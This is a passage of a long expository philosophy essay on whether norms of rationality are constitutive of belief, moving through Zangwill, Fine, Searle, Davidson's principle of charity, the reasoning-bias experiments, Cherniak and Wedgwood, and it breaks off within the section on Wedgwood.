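# Constitutive and merely evaluative readings of the normativity of belief

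## What it means to say that beliefs are subject to norms

Belief, desire, hope, fear and intention are propositional attitudes, which are mental states in which a person takes a stance on a proposition, called the content of the state. Two people can have different attitudes to the same content, as when one believes that it is Sunday and the other merely hopes so. They can also have the same attitude to different contents, as when one believes that it is Sunday and the other believes that it is Monday.

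People explain and predict one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and intentions, and they also criticise one another for them. A person may hold a belief against all the evidence, believe two things that contradict each other, or intend to catch a train and do nothing about getting to the station. Each of these people violates a standard of rationality, which philosophers call a rational norm. Such a norm requires, or sometimes permits, a person to hold, drop or combine attitudes. It differs from the norms of morality, law or etiquette, which may apply to the same person at the same time.

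Nearly everyone accepts that beliefs are open to this sort of criticism. Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, calls it "relatively uncontroversial" that attitudes have normative properties. Philosophers disagree about whether those properties have anything to do with what a belief is. McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, list more than a dozen defenders of the view that being subject to norms is part of the essence of belief, but find surprisingly few arguments for it.

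The dispute matters partly because it bears on eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs or desires. Eliminativists treat folk psychology, the everyday practice of describing, explaining and predicting people by their beliefs and desires, as a theory. They think this theory is false and the states it describes do not exist. Zangwill names Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich as proponents. Whether brain science could show that there are no beliefs depends on what a state has to be like to count as one. If a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, brain science could show this by finding that nothing in the head plays that role. If rational norms are part of what a belief is, or follow from what it is, it is much less clear that a discovery about causes could settle the matter.

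### Ann, and the requirement she breaks

Ann believes that today is Sunday, and that if today is Sunday, the library is shut. She does not believe that the library is shut, because she has not put the two thoughts together. She has not decided that it is open, either. If p stands for "today is Sunday" and q for "the library is shut", Ann believes p and believes that if p then q, but she does not believe q.

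Most people would say that Ann has slipped up. It takes some care to say which requirement she has broken. The relevant rule of logic is modus ponens, which licenses the step from p, and if p then q, to q. But modus ponens is about propositions, and nothing in it concerns what anyone should think. A norm for Ann needs an "ought", and there is more than one place to put it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) gives general schemas for conditional requirements, which come out as follows in her case, with B for "Ann believes that" and O for "it ought to be that":

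- Narrow scope: if Ann believes p and believes that if p then q, she ought to believe q. In symbols, (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → O(Bq).
- Wide scope: Ann ought to be such that, if she believes p and believes that if p then q, she believes q. In symbols, O((Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq).

The narrow-scope "ought" covers only the last belief, so once Ann has the other two, she can comply only by believing that the library is shut. The wide-scope "ought" covers the whole conditional, so she can also comply by giving up one of the beliefs she started from. Suppose that it is really Saturday, and that the newspaper on Ann's table has the date on it. On the narrow-scope form, she still ought to believe that the library is shut, on the basis of a belief she should already have dropped. The wide-scope form avoids this, but it never implies that Ann ought to believe q, however good her grounds for p and for the conditional.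 That conclusion would need a further norm, such as one about evidence.

Zangwill softens the problem differently, by treating rational requirements as pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. If you seem to see a dagger, that makes it rational to some extent to believe that there is one, even if you know that you are hallucinating and should not believe it all things considered. A narrow-scope requirement of this weaker sort implies only that something counts in favour of Ann's believing q. Ann currently violates the requirement in either form.

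The requirement Ann breaks is what Zangwill calls a horizontal norm, one that relates attitudes to one another. Other horizontal norms are that it is rational to believe what you seem to perceive, and that someone who wills an end and believes that something is a means to it ought to will the means. Vertical norms relate an attitude to the world. The usual example is the truth norm, according to which one ought to, or may, believe a proposition only if it is true. A thinker can satisfy norms of one kind while breaching norms of the other. If it is Saturday, Ann's belief about the day breaches the truth norm, and better reasoning about the library would not change that. Similarly, a brain in a vat might reason impeccably from one false belief to the next.

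Philosophers have struggled to word the truth norm exactly. "One ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true" would oblige everyone to believe every truth, which nobody could do. Weakening it to "only if" removes that demand, but then a proposition's being false implies only that one is not obliged to believe it, so believing it could still be permitted. McHugh and Whiting discuss Whiting's own proposal, that one may believe a proposition if and only if it is true. Much of the argument against normative accounts of belief is about formulas like these. Zangwill regards that argument as beside the point, since the norms he takes to be essential to attitudes are horizontal.

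Norms might bear on either the attitude or the content of Ann's state. A philosopher may hold that norms help to make the state a belief that today is Sunday rather than a hope, or that they help to give it its content, so that it concerns Sunday and not Monday. Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, separates these questions from each other and from parallel questions about language. Some philosophers try to get from one claim to the other. Paul Boghossian, for example, argues that nobody could grasp the notion of content without grasping the part that contents play in belief, so that if belief is normative, content is too, though opponents contest this. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss further distinguish the claim that norms follow from a state's having a content from the claim that norms fix which content it has.

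### Where the norm stands

Even if everyone agrees that Ann ought to revise her beliefs, there are still three accounts of how that "ought" relates to the nature of belief.

On the constitutive reading, rational norms are part of the definition of belief. On the consequential reading, belief by its nature brings norms with it, but that nature is not itself normative. Zangwill defends this view, which he calls Weak Normative Essentialism. On the merely evaluative reading, people can judge beliefs by norms that come from elsewhere, and nothing about being a belief depends on those norms. Gideon Rosen, whom McHugh and Whiting quote, describes this last possibility as one in which non-normative materials make up all the facts about what people believe, and an independent body of norms then applies to those facts.

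On the merely evaluative reading, the standard for a belief comes from outside belief. Someone who holds this reading may think that Ann ought to believe q, that it would be good if she did, or both. "Evaluative" therefore has a broader sense here than it often has in moral philosophy, where it contrasts with "deontic". In that usage, which Laurier follows, deontic judgements concern what one ought to do or may do, and evaluative judgements concern what is good or bad.

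Even if no belief could be free of rational norms, it would not follow that being subject to norms is part of what belief is. Fine's *Essence and Modality* illustrates why with an example unrelated to belief. On standard views about sets, if Socrates exists, then the set whose only member is Socrates must also exist, and he must belong to it. Belonging to the set is therefore a necessary property of his, but it is not part of what he is, because understanding the nature of a person doesn't require knowing which sets he is in. Having Socrates as its member is, however, exactly what makes the set the one it is. Socrates is also necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, though nothing in his nature has any special connection with it.

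Fine's diagnosis is that the notion of necessity does not distinguish between the sources of necessary truths. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set because of the set's nature, not his own. Stating a thing's essence is more like defining it, or saying what it is, than like listing what it could not lack.

Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* describes attempts to save the older view by counting only some necessary properties, such as intrinsic ones, as essential. The restriction to intrinsic properties handles the case of Socrates and his set, but it appears to exclude too much. Some philosophers think a person's origin in a particular egg and sperm is part of what that person is, which would make it an essential property, though apparently not an intrinsic one. Nencha (2026), in *What went wrong with modal responses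 to Fine?*, finds none of these attempts fully satisfactory and proposes another. Williamson, in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, instead attacks the original argument, on the ground that similar arguments about the natural numbers are provably unsound.

A norm may necessarily apply to beliefs without being part of what belief is. McHugh and Whiting illustrate this with the claim that whatever is pleasurable ought to be promoted. If that claim is true, it is presumably true necessarily. It still would not show that pleasure is normative in its nature, since what pleasure is and what people ought to do about it seem to be separate matters. Similarly, perhaps nobody could have Ann's two beliefs without being required to draw the conclusion or revise them. That would not refute the merely evaluative reading, because the necessity might come from norms of reasoning that apply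 to all beliefs. To refute that reading, one would have to show that the necessity comes from the nature of belief itself.

A claim about the essence of belief also differs from a claim about the concept of belief. Being H2O is part of the essence of water, as McHugh and Whiting point out, but people had the concept of water long before they knew any chemistry. So it would be no objection to the constitutive reading that many people talk competently about beliefs and have never thought of them as normative.

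The distinction between the constitutive and the consequential reading relies on another of Fine's ideas, which Miller (2022) explains in *On the Reduction of Constitutive to Consequential Essence* using the same set. Being a set is constitutively essential to the set containing Socrates because it is directly part of that set's definition. Being a set or a set is consequentially essential to it because this follows logically from the definition, though nobody would include it there.

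Zangwill adopts these labels and says that rational norms are consequentially essential to attitudes, but he does not mean quite the same relation as Fine. Fine's consequences are logical, whereas Zangwill means that the nature of an attitude explains why the person who has it is subject to certain norms, and that generating those norms is essential to the attitude. "It is a set or a set" plainly follows from "it is a set", but "Ann ought to believe q" does not follow from a description of Ann's beliefs that contains no "ought", if Hume's law is right. That law is the principle that no normative conclusion validly follows from wholly non-normative premises. Anyone who holds the consequential reading therefore has to say what connects an attitude's nature to the norms.

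There is also no agreed way to tell where a definition stops and its consequences begin. Fine has suggested starting from everything that is consequentially essential to a thing and removing whatever holds because of something else on the list. Miller objects with an example from programming. Suppose a programmer declares that a variable is Boolean and that its value is always 1. Being Boolean means having a value of either 1 or 0, so that condition is part of the variable's definition. But the condition also follows from the value being 1, so Fine's procedure removes it. This objection makes it harder to decide between the two readings of belief by applying a ready-made test.

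### Rules that make a game and rules that govern one

Philosophers often explain the constitutive reading by comparing belief with a game. Searle, in *Constitutive Rules*, distinguishes rules that regulate existing forms of behaviour from rules that make new forms possible. Table manners regulate eating, which people did before there were any such manners. Without the rules of chess, however, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could castle or give checkmate.

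On the constitutive reading, rational norms relate to believing roughly as the rules of chess relate to playing chess. On the merely evaluative reading, they are more like table manners. Ann believes badly in the way that someone who eats peas off a knife eats badly, by a standard that eating does not depend on. The consequential reading fits neither comparison neatly. On that reading, one could describe believing without mentioning its rules, as one can with eating, but the rules would still arise from believing itself.

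Searle's early formula for a constitutive rule was "in context C, doing X counts as doing Y". In soccer, kicking the ball into the netted box counts as scoring a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning and content treats the formula as too narrow, because some constitutive rules are plain prohibitions. The rule against spearing an opponent with the stick, for example, is part of what makes the game ice hockey. On a better definition, a set of rules is constitutive of an activity if nobody can engage in the activity unless the rules are in force.

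A rule can be in force for someone who does not obey it. Hockey players do spear each other on purpose, and they get a penalty because they are still playing hockey when they do it. Searle thought that to play a game one must follow its rules or at least try to. Reiland argues instead that the rules only have to apply to the player, who may foul or cheat and still be playing. The same entry distinguishes several ways in which a rule might be in force for someone. The person might act from it, accept it without always acting on it, or be subject to it regardless of what they think, as citizens are subject to laws they have never accepted.

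If this carries over to belief, then someone can break a norm that defines belief and still be a believer. Not everyone thinks it carries over. In *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, García-Carpintero discusses the claim, suggested by Kevin Mulligan and defended by Glüer and Wikforss, that constitutive and normative accounts are at odds. One way to see the worry is to suppose that a state counts as a belief only if it conforms to some principle. A state that failed to conform would then not be a belief at all, not even a bad one. The principle would settle what beliefs are but would not require anything of anyone.

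### What a person must be like to be a believer

The worry is most serious for theories that require believers to conform, which many normative theories do not. A theory may require subjection, meaning only that the norm applies to the person. It may require a disposition, meaning that the person tends to conform, despite occasional lapses from tiredness or distraction. Or it may require compliance, meaning that the person does conform for the most part. Ann is plainly subject to a requirement to put her beliefs in order. Whether she has the disposition depends on what she would do if someone asked her about the library. One slip about opening hours doesn't settle whether she complies for the most part, since that also depends on her other beliefs.

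Zangwill insists that being subject to norms implies neither of the others, and complains that many theories tacitly assume that it does. The many experiments showing how badly people reason are then a problem for those theories. McHugh and Whiting draw the same distinction. They say that evidence that people often violate the norms of belief may count against the view that beliefs must satisfy those norms, but not against the view that beliefs must be subject to them.

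Theories differ in how much they require of a believer and, independently, in where they place the norm, so the main positions can be arranged in a grid.

| | Subjection at most | Disposition to conform | Compliance for the most part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constitutive** | The "strong" view that Zangwill once held and now rejects | Wedgwood | Davidson, if his principle is a norm |
| **Consequential** | Zangwill | | |
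| **Merely evaluative** | Rey | Papineau; Glüer and Wikforss | |

Donald Davidson held that speakers are by nature mostly rational, and that the best interpretation of a person is the one that makes them as coherent and as right as possible. Philosophers disagree about whether that principle is a norm. Ralph Wedgwood defines attitudes by dispositions to reason rationally, and argues that nobody can specify these dispositions without using a normative word such as "rational".

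Dispositions appear in the bottom row because a philosopher can think that nobody is a believer without some tendency to reason as modus ponens licenses, and still deny that this involves norms, as long as the tendency can be described in causal terms. Functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles, is the standard way of doing this. McHugh and Whiting cite David Papineau, and Glüer and Wikforss, for non-normative accounts of this type. Glüer and Wikforss also argue that belief cannot be subject to a norm of truth, which is more than the row requires. Georges Rey doubts even that a state must come with rational dispositions to be a belief.

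### What each reading makes of Ann

If believers must mostly comply with the norms, Ann can lapse over the library and still count as believing that it is Sunday, but there is a limit to how many such lapses she can have. An interpreter credits her with that belief because it makes sense of most of what she says and does. If she failed in the same way about closing times, trains, dinner and everything else, at some point there would no longer be any good reason to say that she believed these things.

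A theorist who holds that belief requires a rational disposition will want to know why Ann has not drawn the conclusion. If she is tired, or has not thought about the library today, she may still have the disposition, but something has interfered with it. If she considered both premises with a clear head, understood them, and still felt no inclination to believe q, the theorist would have grounds to doubt that she believes the premises.

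If being subject to the requirements is enough for belief, Ann believes p and believes the conditional however obtuse she is about q. The strong view and the consequential reading agree about this, so no observation of Ann could decide between them, but they explain the link between belief and the requirements differently. On the strong view, for Ann to believe that it is Sunday just is for her to be subject to certain requirements. On the consequential reading, she is subject to the requirements because of what she believes. This is the more natural thing to say, and it is Zangwill's reason for giving up the strong view.

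On the merely evaluative reading, Ann's having two beliefs and lacking a third is in itself only a fact about her psychology. A logic teacher can criticize her for it, and so can a friend who doesn't want her to walk there to return her books and find the door locked. Their criticisms rest on standards of good reasoning or on the usefulness of true beliefs to her, and Ann would have exactly the same beliefs if there were no such standards.

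## The view that a believer must be mostly rational

Of the philosophers in the grid, Davidson sets the strictest requirements for being a believer. He thinks that a creature whose attitudes were mostly inconsistent with one another, or mostly wrong about its surroundings, would have no thoughts at all, rather than merely being a bad thinker. His argument starts from the practical problem of working out what another person believes.

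### How an interpreter gets started

Suppose you and a friend see a ketch sail past, and he tells you to look at the handsome yawl. Both kinds of boat have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands, so he may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson uses this case to show that the sentences a person accepts depend both on what he believes and on what his words mean. If you know one of these, you can work out the other.

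You already know a good deal about what a friend believes and what their words mean. Davidson asks how you would interpret someone whose language you don't know at all. At first, the most you could learn is which sentences she holds true, and when. You can't use her beliefs to work out what the sentences mean, because you would need to understand the sentences to find out most of her beliefs. Davidson's solution is to assume first that she agrees with you about most things. If she holds a certain sentence true when it is raining and not otherwise, you take the sentence to mean that it is raining. You then adjust these guesses to fit one another until you have a reasonably simple account of her whole language.

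Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. "Charity is forced on us", Davidson writes, because you can't find a speaker mistaken about anything until you have some systematic reading of her sentences. He therefore doesn't regard it as a kindness, or as a gamble that might go wrong. The principle allows for errors that you can explain, such as misjudging a boat in fog, and makes them possible to detect. You can only say that your friend is wrong to call a boat a yawl if you assume that he is talking about boats and can see this one.

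The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* separates charity as correspondence, where an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true, from charity as coherence, where the interpreter assumes that they are mostly consistent. This is roughly the distinction between vertical and horizontal norms. The story about rain mainly supports correspondence. Davidson's case for coherence relies on the further claim that a belief's content depends partly on its relations to the person's other attitudes.

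Davidson approaches this claim in *Mental Events* (1970) by trying to say, without using any mental words, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. Perhaps the man believes it if he says "Yes" when someone asks him. But that shows what he believes only if he understands English, means to answer, and takes the noise he heard as a question. Each repair to the definition requires another condition about his mind. *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985) uses the example of believing that it is about to rain. Someone with that belief who wants to stay dry will tend to act on it, for example by carrying an umbrella. If she also thinks that whenever it rains it pours, she will expect it to pour. If enough of these connections are missing, we no longer have any grounds for calling it a belief about rain.

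Davidson compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If you seemed to find three rods that broke this rule, you might decide that your test for "longer than" was faulty, or that the rods were bending. You could not simply accept the result, because without the rule there is no consistent way to assign lengths to the rods. Davidson thinks that you similarly cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time, but only as part of a theory of all their attitudes. In that theory the attitudes must be largely consistent, because too much confusion would leave nothing for the person to be confused about.

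### Charity as a method and as a condition on belief

So far, this is an argument about interpreters. Even if nobody could work out what a person believed without assuming that she was mostly rational, she might not have to be rational to have beliefs. Someone deciphering an unknown script has to assume that the inscriptions make sense in order to begin, but some of them may still be nonsense. If charity were only a method of interpretation, a creature could have many beliefs that were so badly organised that no interpreter would ever discover them. Its existence would be compatible with all three readings of the normativity of belief, including the merely evaluative one.

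Davidson needs another premise to turn the method into a condition on belief. One candidate is that there is nothing more to a person's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could discover. A creature that nobody could interpret would then have no beliefs. But anyone who regards beliefs as inner states with causes and effects will ask why those states should depend on whether an interpreter could find them.

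A better candidate is Davidson's claim that a belief gets its content from its place in the pattern. He says that the comparison with length understates this point, since it captures only the need to test each attribution of a belief against a whole theory. If beliefs get their content this way, a state without enough of the right connections is not a belief about rain, and a creature whose states all lacked such connections would have no beliefs. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone is trying to interpret the creature.

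Davidson's argument does depend on the connections being rational. He says that beliefs are identified first by their causal relations to objects and events in the world, and only second by their relations to one another. An opponent could hold that the causal relations are enough, so that a state regularly produced by rain might be about rain even in someone who drew silly conclusions from it. The umbrella example counts against this, but it does so because the failure is so glaring. Nobody thinks of denying that Ann has beliefs about the library. So Davidson gives good reasons to think that a believer's attitudes must cohere to some extent, but not that any particular connection is indispensable.

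He accepts the last part. He says there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality and no way to settle in advance how far someone can depart from them and still be intelligible. But he denies that observation could show that a thinker lacks rationality altogether: "Rationality, in this primitive sense, is a condition of having thoughts at all."

### How a mostly rational person can be irrational

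Davidson once walked into the wrong house. He lived in a row of attached houses in Princeton, and one warm afternoon he went in through a neighbour's open door, found the neighbour's wife there, and sat down. When she offered him a drink, he thought it exceptionally kind of her to do so in his own home. He noticed that someone had moved the furniture, and then that much of it was new, and he assumed his wife was responsible. He realised where he was only when he saw that the stairs and the fireplace were on the wrong side.

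The belief that he was at home was false, but Davidson doesn't think it was irrational by itself. If he was irrational, it was because he accepted that a person who keeps having to invent strange explanations should consider another hypothesis, but didn't consider one. In his view, all irrationality of this sort is inner inconsistency, a conflict among a person's attitudes or between those attitudes and the person's own principles.

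Davidson argues that everyone who has attitudes accepts the basic standards, whether they know it or not, since otherwise they would have no attitudes. A lapse is then always a lapse by standards the person accepts. This is his answer to the objection that a person might not accept them. His father, for example, when accused of contradicting himself, sometimes replied that he would do so if he wanted to. Davidson admits that "accept" is a misleading word for something nobody could decide to reject.

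Davidson still has to explain how one mind can contain the conflict. He thinks that a person can believe p and also believe not-p, if something keeps the two beliefs apart, but that nobody can believe "p and not-p" while seeing that it has that form. On his view, an interpreter who attributes such a belief has made a mistake. To explain the cases that do occur, he supposes that the mind has partly separate compartments. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he adds that a mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. A young man's wish to have shapely calves may cause him to believe that he has them, though the wish is no evidence that he does.

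### Whether the required pattern is a norm

The comparison with length raises a problem for using Davidson's argument to show that belief is normative. Rods must satisfy the rule about "longer than" to have lengths, but they have no obligation to satisfy it, and nobody criticises them for how they behave. If attitudes must form a largely consistent pattern to be attitudes, this too may be a purely descriptive fact about them. Rey makes a similar comparison with Boyle's idealised account of gases, which has no implications for how gases morally ought to behave. He thinks idealised accounts of how people reason need not have implications for how they ought to reason either.

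Davidson often writes of a "normative element" in the attribution of attitudes, and Yoo, in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, finds four ideas under this heading. The first is that people can evaluate attitudes as justified or unjustified. The second is that people use rational principles to advise others and to correct themselves. Neither idea sets attitudes apart in the way Davidson wants, since people can also evaluate clocks and livers, and using a principle to give advice does not make it part of what the advice is about. The third is that norms help to determine which attitude a person has. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and if she generally failed to make such connections, she would not have these beliefs. The fourth is that an interpreter, unlike a physicist studying quarks, has to find her subject rational by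 her own standards.

The third idea matters most for the constitutive reading. But an opponent can replace "should believe" with "will generally be found to believe", and the explanation of why the believer counts as having a belief about Tahiti seems to work just as well. The fourth idea marks a real difference between psychology and physics. It shows that interpreters use norms of their own, but not that the person they are interpreting is under an obligation.

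Müller argues in *Minimal Rationality* that whether this step succeeds depends on what kind of rationality a believer must have. He starts from Ronald de Sousa's principle, in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), that a state counts as an attitude only if it is rational under some true description. De Sousa's condition applies to each attitude separately, whereas Davidson's applies to a person's attitudes as a whole. De Sousa's is also easier to meet. A desire for something bad can meet it, because the desire makes sense when considered in isolation and only in light of what the person sees as good about its object.

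De Sousa explained the principle by saying that each type of attitude has a formal object, the property that makes an attitude of that type correct. The formal object of belief is truth, that of desire is goodness, and that of fear is danger. This lets him include attitudes whose objects are not propositions, such as fear of a dog.

Müller asks whether the rationality in this principle is coherence or responsiveness to reasons. De Sousa's official statements favour coherence, since he says that rationality rules out certain combinations of attitudes but never requires any particular attitude. On this interpretation, Ann breaks the wide-scope requirement. But de Sousa also says that fear of a dog is intelligible only if something about the dog, such as its growling, makes sense of the fear. Müller takes this to mean that an attitude must be a response to an apparent reason. In support, he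 points out that it would be odd to say that someone believes p, but not because p appears at all true to them.

The difference matters because Müller thinks that coherence requirements have trouble giving anyone a reason to comply. He assumes that a person can base a belief only on considerations that bear on whether it is true. Ann's beliefs would fit together better if she concluded that the library was shut, but that is not evidence that the library is shut or that today isn't Sunday. So if she has a reason to be coherent, she could not base any of the changes that would make her coherent on that reason. One might reply that it is a reason to think the matter over, not a reason for any particular belief. This reply would save part of the requirement, but only as a norm about what to do with one's mind, not directly about what to believe.

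If rationality is instead a matter of responding to apparent reasons, the problem is different: an apparent reason may not be a real one. Müller answers with a story about Gerhard, who leads an underground band in East Germany. A bandmate disguises himself as a State Security officer and offers Gerhard permission to travel if he will inform on the others, and Gerhard agrees. He hasn't betrayed anyone to the police, but he has wronged his friends, because he owed their relationship more respect. Müller suggests that truth has a value that calls for similar respect, so someone who ignores what looks like good evidence makes a real mistake even if the evidence is misleading.

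Müller presents this as a sketch, and it creates a problem for the constitutive reading, because the norm now gets its force from the value of truth. Someone who holds the merely evaluative reading could accept all of this and add that the value of truth is the sort of outside standard they had in mind. Müller can respond that truth is the formal object of belief, so the standard is internal to belief. But then belief is normative because of its connection with truth, and the fact that believers mostly comply with the norm doesn't help explain why.

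### The reasoning experiments

People might not show the required pattern, whether or not it is a norm. From the 1960s onwards, psychologists found that people make systematic errors in reasoning. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) describes a version of Peter Wason's selection task in which subjects see four cards, each with one half masked. They must say which masks to remove to find out whether, for these cards, a circle on the left always goes with a circle on the right. The correct choices are the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, since only these could break the rule. Of 128 university students, five got it right. Most of the others chose only the card with a circle on the left, or that card and the one with a circle on the right. Some subjects saw the masks removed, agreed that the card they had ignored made the rule false,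 and still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

People did much better than with abstract rules when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, with 22 of 24 subjects choosing correctly. Realistic content alone doesn't seem to explain this. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, Griggs and Cox (1982) found no such improvement on a postal problem among American students, who had no experience of such a rule. But when the rule was that people drinking beer must be over nineteen, nearly three quarters of their subjects solved the problem. Many later experiments have also found poor performance with abstract rules.

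In their best-known experiment on judgements of probability, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Stich reports a similar result from their earlier work, in which subjects thought a man more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer.

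A charitable interpreter may suspect that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, much as your friend on the boat may mean something else by "yawl". But more than half of the subjects still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman used a version that said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Later experimenters also found the error, at varying rates. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that significantly fewer people made it if they could earn a little money by answering correctly. Letting subjects discuss the problem reduced the number further, especially in groups of three.

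These findings are a serious problem for anyone who thinks believers must be perfectly rational. Stich's main target is Daniel Dennett, who held that describing someone as having beliefs presupposes that they are fully rational. Stich replies that Wason's subjects plainly believed they had chosen the right cards, and vigorously defended their choice. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, likewise argue that psychologists and economists may have good reasons to interpret people as irrational.

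Davidson's view is harder to refute in this way, because he only requires believers to be rational on the whole. To fail Wason's test, a student has to understand the instructions, remember the rule, recognise a circle and want to give the right answer. An experimenter who thought that subjects could do none of these things would have no grounds for calling their answers wrong. Other findings bear more directly on Davidson's basic principles, which include fitting one's beliefs to all of one's evidence. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues asked subjects to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. They then told subjects that the scores were invented and showed them the sheet that had assigned them to succeed or fail. Those assigned to succeed still rated their own ability at the task higher than average subjects rated theirs. If people regularly violate even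 this principle, Davidson has to assume that they follow it in the great majority of other cases, and nobody has counted those cases.

Stich's alternative is a stronger objection to the constitutive reading than the experiments themselves. He suggests that when people attribute beliefs to someone, they assume that the person is similar to them, not that the person is rational. They can easily describe errors they can imagine making, and have trouble only when the errors are too strange. This explains why a blatant contradiction makes an interpreter reconsider, which was among the best evidence for charity. But similarity to the interpreter is not a rational norm. If Stich is right, a believer has to be rational only because, and only as far as, their interpreters are.

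### How much rationality is enough

In an earlier paper, *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argues that believers must be rational to some degree, but not perfectly. If belief required no rationality, a person would believe whatever they would assent to, and nobody could predict what people will do from what they believe. But people do this constantly. Sherlock Holmes, for example, finds out where an opponent has hidden a photograph by having Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", because he expects her to rush to save it. If belief required perfect rationality, no human being would have any beliefs, since a single belief has infinitely many logical consequences and people have limited memory and time.

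Cherniak's general condition is that someone with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions, meaning those that would tend to satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. They must therefore also make some of the sound inferences that would help them choose such actions. Suppose a man is said to believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. He knows that he is standing below the dam, and he doesn't want to drown. If he could never conclude that the dam will break, or draw any other useful conclusion, then on Cherniak's account he would not have these beliefs, even if he were good at pointless inferences such as deducing "p and p" from p. Cherniak adds that a believer must not attempt too many inappropriate actions, since otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually qualify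 as having any given set of beliefs.

The obvious objection is that "some" and "too many" are vague. Ann fails to draw one conclusion and still has her beliefs, and a man who draws none has none, but Cherniak's conditions don't settle where between these cases a person stops having beliefs. Davidson faces the same objection because he declines to list the basic principles. It is also unclear what to count. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, describes a mental module (a component of the mind that works largely on its own) so irrational that charity would seem to deny it any attitudes. If the person as a whole is rational enough, a defender of charity has to say whether the module's failings matter.

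The lack of a sharp boundary is not a decisive objection. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Belief might similarly come in degrees, or have borderline cases with no fact of the matter. It would be a more serious problem if people drew the line wherever they happened to stop finding someone intelligible, because the requirement would then depend on the interpreter, as Stich suspects.

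A vague threshold causes more trouble for the claim that the requirement is a norm. People criticise Ann for breaking a norm that applies to her two beliefs about Sunday and the library. She breaks it even though she draws more than enough conclusions to meet Cherniak's condition for being a believer. So that condition is not the norm by which people judge her, and meeting it doesn't explain why she is subject to that norm.

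A defender of the constitutive reading could answer that the two are connected, because we can't say what the minimum is a minimum of without mentioning good reasoning. Cherniak's own definitions seem to avoid this, since neither contains an "ought". An inference is sound if its conclusion follows from premises the person believes, and an action is apparently appropriate if it would satisfy the person's desires supposing their beliefs were true. Wedgwood, who requires a disposition rather than compliance, thinks that any such description needs normative words. Zangwill drops the condition altogether.

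## Wedgwood: attitudes defined by rational dispositions

Wedgwood requires only that believers have a disposition to reason well, which is less than Davidson requires. But he argues that nobody can describe this disposition without using normative words. He develops the argument in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), gives a shorter version in *Normativism defended* (2007), which is one side of a debate with Rey, and returns to the subject in *The Normativity of the Intentional* (2009).

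### Attitudes and norms that depend on each other

Wedgwood is looking for what he calls real definitions, which state what a property is and not merely what a word means. Like Fine, he treats facts about essence as more basic than facts about necessity. In *Unnatural Normativity?*, a critical notice of the book, McPherson explains the book's central thesis: intentional and normative properties are "essentially interdependent". Intentional properties, such as believing that it is Sunday or planning to return a library book, involve having a thought about something. According to the thesis, a correct account of any intentional property has to mention normative properties, and vice versa.

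To show that norms depend on attitudes, Wedgwood starts from the claim that a rational person who judges that they ought to do something also intends to do it, at least under suitable conditions. He explains this by defining the concept of a practical "ought" through its role in planning. If you believe that you ought to return a book tomorrow, you are rationally committed to including that in your ideal plan for tomorrow. Plans are intentional states, so an account of this "ought" has to mention intentional states.

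The claim that attitudes depend on norms matters more for the nature of belief. Wedgwood holds that standards of correctness and rationality tend to causally regulate every concept and type of attitude in the people who have it, and that this tendency is essential to the concept or attitude. In his *Introduction* to the volume containing the debate with Rey, Cohen uses the concept of "and" to show how these standards fit together. A correctness condition fixes what the concept contributes to the truth of a thought, so "it is cold and wet" is true only if it is both. Principles of rationality distinguish rational uses of the concept from irrational ones. For example, it is rational to infer that it is cold from the thought that it is cold and wet, but not to infer that it is cold and wet merely from the thought that it is cold.

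### From dispositions to norms

Wedgwood's argument for this claim has five steps:

1. A thinker's dispositions, perhaps together with those of her community, fix which concepts and attitudes she has.
2. Only her essentially rational dispositions do this.
3. A disposition to reason in a certain way is rational only if it is sensitive to defeating conditions, which are circumstances in which she ought not to reason in that way.
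4. Nobody can specify a disposition of this kind without using normative terms.
5. So an account of what it is to have a concept or an attitude must use normative terms.

Opponents of normative accounts can accept much of the first step, since functionalists also define mental states partly by what people are disposed to do. McPherson thinks Wedgwood's brief arguments for it show only that dispositions play some role in fixing a person's concepts. That leaves room for other factors, such as how she acquired those dispositions.

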